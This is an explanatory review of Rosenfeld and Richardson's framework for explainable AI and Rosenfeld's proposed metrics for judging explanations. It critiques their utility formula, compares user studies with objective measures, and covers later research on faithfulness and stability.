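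An explanation may be for a regular user, an expert, or an outside body such as a regulator. Regular users usually need something short and focused, while a scientist or lawyer may spend hours on the details. Giving an explanation to the wrong audience can waste effort and also be dangerous, since an explanation of a security system written for its designer would also help an attacker.

In discussing regulators, Rosenfeld and Richardson quote the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, as entitling people to a "meaningful explanation of the logic involved" in automated decisions. The regulation's actual wording is "meaningful information about the logic involved". The difference matters because lawyers have disagreed over whether the law creates a right to an explanation.

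When an explanation should be given depends on its purpose. A user deciding whether to rely on the agent needs it before the task starts, as does a regulator who wants to prevent an unfair decision. An explanation during the task can preserve trust when the agent makes an error. Explanations after the task help investigators and researchers. It is hard to check fairness in advance with tools that build an interpretation separately from the model, because the model may use different logic from the interpretation. Rosenfeld and Richardson therefore recommend transparent models or an analysis of the features for this check.

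Rosenfeld and Richardson complain that the field had neglected most of these questions. Their table of earlier work has 70 entries on what to show and 18 on the other four questions combined.

### Six ways to produce an interpretation

Rosenfeld and Richardson sort methods for producing an interpretation into six groups and rank the groups by faithfulness and explicitness. They offer the ranking as a guideline because methods within a group vary.

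| Method | In the heart-risk example | Faithfulness | Explicitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent model | The doctor reads a small decision tree | High | High |
| Feature selection or analysis | The doctor sees the few features most closely tied to risk | High alongside a transparent model, otherwise lower | Often high |
| Model tool | A small tree imitates a neural network for all patients | Lower | Potentially very high |
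| Outcome tool | A separate program estimates what drove one patient's result | Lower | Potentially very high |
| Visualization | A heat map marks the part of a heart scan that affected the result most | Usually low | Usually low for regular users |
| Prototypes | The doctor sees similar patients from the records | Low | Higher than for most visualizations |

The last four are post-hoc methods, which are applied to a model after its training. Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton built one example of a model tool, a decision tree trained with the help of a neural network. It was less accurate than the network, but people could follow it. LIME, an outcome tool, alters an input slightly and measures how the model's output changes. Visualizations vary the most. A map of the important parts of an image leaves out what the model does with them. A partial dependence plot shows how the average prediction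 changes with one feature, and it can be fairly faithful and easy to read.

Transparent models can become hard to read. A decision tree with thousands of rules is faithful but no longer explicit. The nearest-neighbour method, which classifies a patient by the most similar past patients, is clear only if it uses one or a few of them. Rosenfeld and Richardson also accept that black-box models are often more accurate, though they call their chart of this trade-off somewhat simplified. They see promise in generalized additive models, which give each feature its own curve and add up the results. Such a model can capture a risk that rises steeply after a certain age, and a doctor can still inspect the age curve by itself.

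The high rating for feature analysis is harder to accept. Rosenfeld and Richardson favour filters, such as the information gain used for MARK-BE, because a filter works on the data without reference to any particular model. But they define faithfulness as a match with the logic of L, and a calculation that never involves L cannot establish that match. They cite a study that cut nearly 200 features to 3 before training a neural network. It is useful to know which three features that network receives, but this doesn't explain how the network combines them. Rosenfeld and Richardson concede only that feature analysis is potentially less faithful when used independently of the model.

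Rosenfeld and Richardson use the heart-risk example to show the value of learning which features would have to change for the model to classify a high-risk patient as low-risk. This helps explain the model, but it is not medical advice, because a patient cannot become younger, and changing a feature to lower the model's estimate will lower the real risk only if that feature is a cause of heart attacks.

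### One score for the whole system

Many earlier papers evaluated explanations with a yes-or-no test of whether the method provided the necessary information. Rosenfeld and Richardson propose separate scores for L, I and E. The score for L, the model, would use standard measures such as accuracy. The score for I, the interpretation, would reflect its explicitness, faithfulness and transparency. For E, they suggest measuring the user's task performance and using established questionnaires on mental workload and ease of use.

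However, they define the third score, E, both as the user's understanding of the model and, in their list of scores, as the user's acceptance of the interpretation. A persuasive justification could raise acceptance without improving the user's understanding of the model, so a high score would not necessarily mean the system was explainable.

To combine everything, the April 2019 preprint gives each goal n an importance, Impₙ, and a grade, Gradeₙ, and multiplies them all together:

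Utility = (Imp₁ × Grade₁) × (Imp₂ × Grade₂) × … × (Impₙ × Gradeₙ)

The importances are all above 0 and sum to 1, and the grades run from 0 to 1. The users, the system's designer or an outside body such as a government would set them.

The formula multiplies the terms so that a model that fails one goal completely gets a utility of zero. Suppose a hospital has three goals for its heart model: accuracy, with an importance of 0.5; explicitness, with 0.3; and fairness between men and women, with 0.2. The model's grades on these goals are 0.9, 0.8 and 0, so its utility is 0.45 × 0.24 × 0, or zero. Adding the terms would have given 0.69, a respectable score for a biased model. Designers must therefore delete any goal they do not need, because a grade of zero on it would also make the utility zero.

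However, the importances fail to affect which of two systems with the same goals ranks higher. The following check is not in the paper. Because multiplication can be done in any order, the formula equals the product of all the importances times the product of all the grades. The first product is the same for both systems, so only the grades can affect the ranking. For example, if one system has grades of 0.9 and 0.5 and another has 0.7 and 0.7, the products of their grades are 0.45 and 0.49, so the second system ranks higher whatever the importances are.

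A weighted geometric mean, which raises each grade to the power of its importance before multiplying, does respond to the weights:

| Importance of the two goals | Preprint's formula: first system | Preprint's formula: second system | Geometric mean: first system | Geometric mean: second system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.113 | 0.123 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.041 | 0.044 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
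| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.041 | 0.044 | 0.53 | 0.70 |

With the geometric mean, the first system scores higher once the first goal's importance exceeds about 0.57. A grade of zero still makes the total zero, as the authors wanted. Without this change, the formula fails at one of its intended tasks, which is to help designers find the best balance when they must trade some accuracy for transparency.

The original formula also penalizes systems for having more goals. A perfect system with two equally important goals scores 0.25, and a perfect system with five scores about 0.0003. The geometric mean gives both a score of 1.

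Because grades are hard to set, Rosenfeld and Richardson suggest that evaluators could simplify them to yes or no. If the grades are multiplied together, a single "no" makes the result zero, so every goal becomes a hard requirement and evaluators can't trade one off against another.

### Legal demands and missing measures

Rosenfeld and Richardson think that black-box models with added explanations do not suit every purpose. They write that only transparency may be enough when the reason for explaining is legal, and that a safety requirement may also rule out other methods. They want people to question the use of black boxes in such cases until interpretations of black boxes match those of transparent models. Cynthia Rudin argued more strongly for transparent models in the same year.

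Rosenfeld and Richardson are more permissive elsewhere in the same discussion. They suggest that showing similar cases may be enough to build an ordinary user's trust, even though such examples are neither very explicit nor faithful. They also suggest that feature analysis will probably satisfy a legal body checking whether a model misuses particular features. Relying on feature analysis for this is risky because a model that never receives a person's ethnicity can still infer much of it from an address, and a list of features would not reveal this.

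Rosenfeld and Richardson acknowledge the largest gap in their account, which is that no accepted measure existed for explicitness or faithfulness. They did not know what scale to use or on what basis to set it, whereas accuracy has standard measures and so, to a lesser extent, does the user's experience. They point to substitutes such as the number of rules in a model, the depth of a tree or the number of features, which are easy to count and give some indication of how hard a model is to read. These counts do not show whether a separate interpretation matches the model, so even a corrected utility formula would lack one of its main inputs.

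Seven years later, researchers often tested faithfulness but still had no settled way to judge explanations. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify the claims in 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. The model's answers matched those of human readers in 88 percent of a small sample. Some 56 percent of the papers claimed to evaluate faithfulness, but only 11 percent formally defined what an explanation was meant to achieve, and 11 percent included a user study. Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explainability methods. About three quarters had found the methods at least moderately helpful, but 44 percent said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and nearly a quarter had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed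 it.

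## The 2021 proposal for measuring explanations

Two years later, *Better Metrics for Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Rosenfeld, 2021) proposed four measures to fill this gap. The six-page paper appeared in a conference track for speculative ideas and reports no experiment. Rosenfeld argues that researchers should measure the explanation itself, because people can respond well to an explanation that has little to do with how the model works.

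### Why user studies may mislead

Rosenfeld imagines a company, XYZ, whose agent looks for cancer in medical images. Radiologists succeed 97 percent of the time and the agent 99.5 percent, but they miss different cancers, so together they could in principle find every one. However, the agent doesn't explain its answers, and the radiologists often trust it when they shouldn't. XYZ wants to know whether explanations would help and how to tell which is best.

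Researchers usually evaluate explanations with user studies, which measure how satisfied people are with an explanation or how well they perform with it. Rosenfeld's main objection is that post-hoc explanations may not be faithful to the model. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with an explanation that is convincing and correctly describes system A. An engineer then replaces A with system B, which reaches its decisions differently, but leaves the explanation unchanged. Users will find the explanation as convincing as before, although it is now false.

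Rosenfeld also warns of confirmation bias, in which researchers design a study that confirms the value of a poor explanation. He bases this warning on an argument by Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. If a post-hoc explanation uses different logic from the model, it is unclear what a user study of the explanation evaluates. If it uses the same logic, the designer could replace the black-box model with the explanation.

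*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) points out that if an explanation agrees with a black box 90 percent of the time, it is wrong for one case in ten, and the user can't tell which. Even near-perfect agreement would not show that the explanation uses the same information as the black box. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica approximated it with a simple model that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model that uses race could closely match the predictions of one that does not.

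Rudin wants designers to build transparent models from the start and says that black boxes are often no more accurate. On data from one Florida county, three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted arrests about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. This evidence mostly concerns tabular data with meaningful features. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision but thinks some forms of transparency are possible there too. Rosenfeld's measures are meant to help when a black box is more accurate and someone has to decide whether the gain justifies using it.

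### The apartment experiments

Rosenfeld cites a study with 3,800 participants as evidence that user studies can fail. In his summary, more detailed explanations hurt performance. In that study, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked people online to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. In each experiment, everyone saw the same apartments and predictions. Some also saw how the model worked (it added $350,000 for each bathroom, for example), while others saw only its output. The model used either two features or eight.

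People who could see the two-feature model were the best at guessing what it would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box followed theirs, although following them more closely would have made their estimates more accurate. The experiment also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high.

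| Experiment | Participants | Main change | Did seeing the model make people less likely to correct its mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | None (New York prices) | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical American levels | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimates before seeing the model | No |
| 4 | 800 | Some people received a warning about unusual apartments | Yes without the warning, no with it |

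Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. The fourth experiment supports this, because a warning about the layout removed the difference.

Rosenfeld's summary fits these results only in part. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights did worst at predicting the model's output and at pricing ordinary apartments. But showing people the two-feature model improved their understanding of it. The explanations were also completely faithful rather than post-hoc, because the weights people saw were the model itself.

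This makes the study hard to use as support for replacing user studies. A visible model with two features would score well on Rosenfeld's measures, yet it made people worse at catching a serious mistake, and XYZ needs its radiologists to catch such mistakes. The researchers found this by testing users, and they recommend more such tests.

### D: the price of a black box

Rosenfeld uses "transparency" and "fidelity" as synonyms in this paper, although in the 2019 account a transparent model had to be easy to understand as well as faithful. The four metrics cover both qualities. D concerns the match between the explanation and the model, R and F concern simplicity, and S concerns stability.

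D compares the performance of the black box, P_b, with that of the best transparent model anyone has found, P_t. The designer assigns a cost, δ, to the loss of transparency and uses the black box only if

P_b − δ > P_t

If XYZ's black box is 99.5 percent accurate and its best transparent model is 95.5 percent accurate, the black box is worth using only if δ is below 0.04. If a better choice of features raises the transparent model to 99 percent, δ must be below 0.005. Rosenfeld suggests using user studies to find the right value of δ for each task.

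The paper also uses δ for the measured gap in performance between two models. A separate symbol would be clearer, because the cost is a judgement about how much accuracy transparency is worth. When Rosenfeld writes that the transparent model should be used if δ is zero, he must mean the gap, since a cost of zero would mean that nobody minded the black box.

The claim that two models are equivalent when the gap is zero has a more serious problem, because equally accurate models can make different mistakes. Suppose two models diagnose the same 1,000 patients and each gets 50 wrong. If their mistakes don't overlap, they disagree on 100 patients, even though both are 95 percent accurate. Rosenfeld compares D to an earlier measure by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, which counted the cases where an explanation and a black box gave different answers. That measure would count the 100 disagreements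 that D misses.

A small gap can also hide the bias that XYZ warns about. If a minority makes up 2 percent of patients and the black box gets a quarter of them wrong, those errors lower its overall accuracy by only half a percentage point. Rosenfeld says that designers should closely inspect any cases where the explanation and the agent differ, but D does not identify them. The size of D also depends on how hard the designer looked for a good transparent model, so a company that prefers its black box could make the gap look large by trying only a weak transparent model.

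### R and F: counting rules and features

R measures the size of an explanation by its number of rules. The first c rules are free, and each further rule costs λ, which is subtracted from the system's performance:

penalty = λ × (number of rules − c), or zero if there are c rules or fewer

With five rules, c = 1 and λ = 0.005, the penalty is 4 × 0.005, or 0.02. A model with 95.5 percent accuracy would score 0.935. If c is 5, the penalty starts with the sixth rule.

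Rudin uses a similar formula to train models. The computer looks for the model that minimizes

share of training cases misclassified + λ × size of the model

If λ is 0.01, the model gains a rule only if that rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Rosenfeld adds the free allowance and uses the formula to score an existing explanation.

Because the penalty is subtracted, its weight can change which system ranks higher, unlike the weights in the 2019 utility formula. In the cruise control study, if each leaf or branch counts as a rule, the experts' 50-rule tree scores higher than the full 1,313-rule tree whenever λ is above about 0.00005, despite being about 7 percentage points less accurate. At 0.005, the value in Rosenfeld's example, the experts' tree still scores higher, but the penalty for each rule is about 100 times as large as at that threshold, and the full tree would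 score about −5.9.

A rule with 12 conditions also counts the same as a rule with one, so a designer could improve R by merging several short rules into one long rule that is harder to read.

F applies the same penalty to the number of features. Rosenfeld suggests that c might be about 7, based on the psychologist George Miller's estimate of how many items people can hold in mind, but leaves the exact number to further research. With ten features, c = 7 and λ = 0.005, the penalty is 0.015. A feature built from several others counts as one if the user understands it as well as a single feature, as with the driving styles in the cruise control study.

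F is easy to calculate, but a neural network and a simple points table that use the same eight features get the same F. The feature analysis in the 2019 account has the same limitation.

### S: stability

S measures whether an explanation survives small changes in the data. Rosenfeld takes the idea from research on feature selection, where, as Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, put it, a method is unstable if a small change in data leads to large changes in the features it chooses. To test this, a researcher draws new samples from the same records, produces an explanation from each, and compares the results. The penalty is

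λ × (1 − similarity)

One measure of similarity is the Jaccard index, the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items in the two sets combined. Suppose a method picks age, sex, smoking and waist size from one sample of patients, and age, sex, smoking and heartburn from another. The sets share three of five features, so their similarity is 0.6. With λ = 0.05, the penalty is 0.05 × (1 − 0.6), or 0.02.

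The Jaccard index gives long lists higher scores. If a method always picks nine features out of ten, any two of its lists must share at least eight, so their similarity is at least 0.8 even if the method picks at random. The index also counts waist size and weight as completely different features, although swapping one for the other may barely change what a doctor learns.

An explanation that never changes would get a perfect score for stability even if it had nothing to do with the model. Rosenfeld mentions a test that can catch this, in which researchers shuffle all the labels in the training data and produce the explanation again. If the explanation stays the same, it does not depend on what the model learned. Rosenfeld's paper has this backwards, treating a lack of similarity after shuffling as the sign of a worthless explanation.

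Rosenfeld later revised his view of stability measures. In *A new definition for feature selection stability analysis*, Lazebnik and Rosenfeld (2024) found that existing measures do not adequately measure how stable a selection remains when data drift over time or missing values are spread unevenly, and they proposed a new definition to address this. Both problems are common in medicine, where equipment changes and doctors order some tests only for certain patients.

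### Can the metrics replace user studies?

Rosenfeld writes that the four metrics cannot be affected by confirmation bias because they do not depend on the task or the explanation method. The counting is free of this bias, but someone still has to choose the penalties, the allowances, the rival transparent model and what counts as a rule. A researcher who favours one method could make these choices in its favour. Rosenfeld proposes setting the penalties through theory or user studies, so the metrics still rely partly on the kind of research he criticizes.

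The experiment by Schuff and colleagues raises a further doubt. They studied HotpotQA, a test in which a program answers a question from parts of ten Wikipedia articles and picks out the sentences that support its answer. A public leaderboard scores programs by how closely their answers and chosen sentences match those that people marked as correct. The researchers asked people online to rate explanations from ten real programs and five artificial ones, including one that paired correct answers with random sentences. The automatic scores correlated poorly with these ratings and became less informative as developers competed to raise them.

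The best reply on Rosenfeld's behalf is that the ratings don't measure faithfulness. Schuff and colleagues assume that the explanations are faithful and study only the quality that people perceive. Rosenfeld objects that people can't perceive faithfulness, so a good measure of it need not match their ratings. The same paper describes an experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues in which people preferred one of two decision aids but performed significantly better with the other.

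This reply works for faithfulness but not for R and F. The number of rules in an explanation matters mainly because people struggle with long explanations, so R is useful only if it predicts how well people understand them. Technical tests can check whether an explanation matches the model, for example by deleting the words the explanation marks as important and measuring how much the output changes. User studies can find out how many rules or features people can handle, provided the studies measure understanding and performance as well as satisfaction.

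*Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) had already proposed high faithfulness as a separate criterion, alongside low complexity and low sensitivity to small changes in the input. The last two resemble Rosenfeld's F and S. His only measure of faithfulness is D, which compares accuracy and can miss differences in logic.

### Later experiments

Rosenfeld had begun testing ways to produce simpler explanations before the proposal appeared. In 2020 he and Matanya Freiman presented a workshop paper on combining lists of features by keeping only the features they share. The lists can come from one selection method run on different samples or from several methods. If three methods all pick age and waist size but disagree about everything else, the combined list contains only those two features. It is shorter than any of the original lists and less likely to depend on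 one method's quirks.

Lazebnik, Bunimovich-Mendrazitsky and Rosenfeld (2024), in *An algorithm to optimize explainability using feature ensembles*, turned this idea into an algorithm called OFEE. It looks for the intersection that best balances a model's performance with its explainability, and users do not have to set any parameters. The researchers tested it on nine standard datasets and measured explainability by the size of the feature set and by its stability. OFEE beat other selection methods by an average of more than 8 percent when they measured size and more than 7 percent when they measured stability.

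OFEE is designed to do well on these measures, which are close to F and S. The results show that it finds small, stable feature sets without losing too much performance, but not that people understand the resulting models better.

*Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension* (Cohen Arbiv, Lovat and colleagues, 2024), a study from 2023, comes closer to answering that question. The researchers used decision trees to teach people to recognize suspected cancer cases that needed further tests. Learning more rules gives people more knowledge but can also overload them, so the researchers looked for the best subset to teach. They found that characteristics of a tree correlated with how well people understood it, then trained a model to predict people's understanding from the tree and choose the best one for teaching. In further experiments with data on Crohn's disease, an inflammation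 of the bowel, people's understanding and classification accuracy both improved significantly.

R needs this kind of user study, which replaces a fixed penalty for each rule with a prediction of understanding learned from people's performance. But the study measures something slightly different from Rosenfeld and Richardson's explainability, because the participants learned to classify cases themselves. A person could learn useful rules from a tree without being able to tell when an agent's advice was wrong.

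Avi Rosenfeld, not Ariel, wrote these papers. The stability article gives his full name, and the dblp bibliography lists both 2024 articles under Avi Rosenfeld, along with a 2023 feature selection paper that he also wrote with Teddy Lazebnik. His CSAuthors entry listed nothing after 2024 as of December 2025.

### Evaluation in 2025 and 2026

More recent work has moved towards combining the two approaches. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which concerns agents that learn from rewards, accepts Rosenfeld's point that people's opinions of an explanation are not enough, but proposes measuring people's behaviour objectively instead. The central measure is "actionability", an explanation's ability to change what people do. Researchers would choose measurements to suit the system's goals and audience. For XYZ, they could count how often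 radiologists correctly overrule the agent. Counting every change in behaviour would not be enough, because an explanation can also lead people to accept a mistake.

*Explainability in Focus*, by Stumpf, Teso and Daly, reports on a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, where researchers worked on reusable experiment designs. The participants wanted standard metrics but also stressed that the context of an evaluation matters. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) systematically reviewed evaluation methods because researchers had still not agreed on any set of metrics, including Rosenfeld's four.
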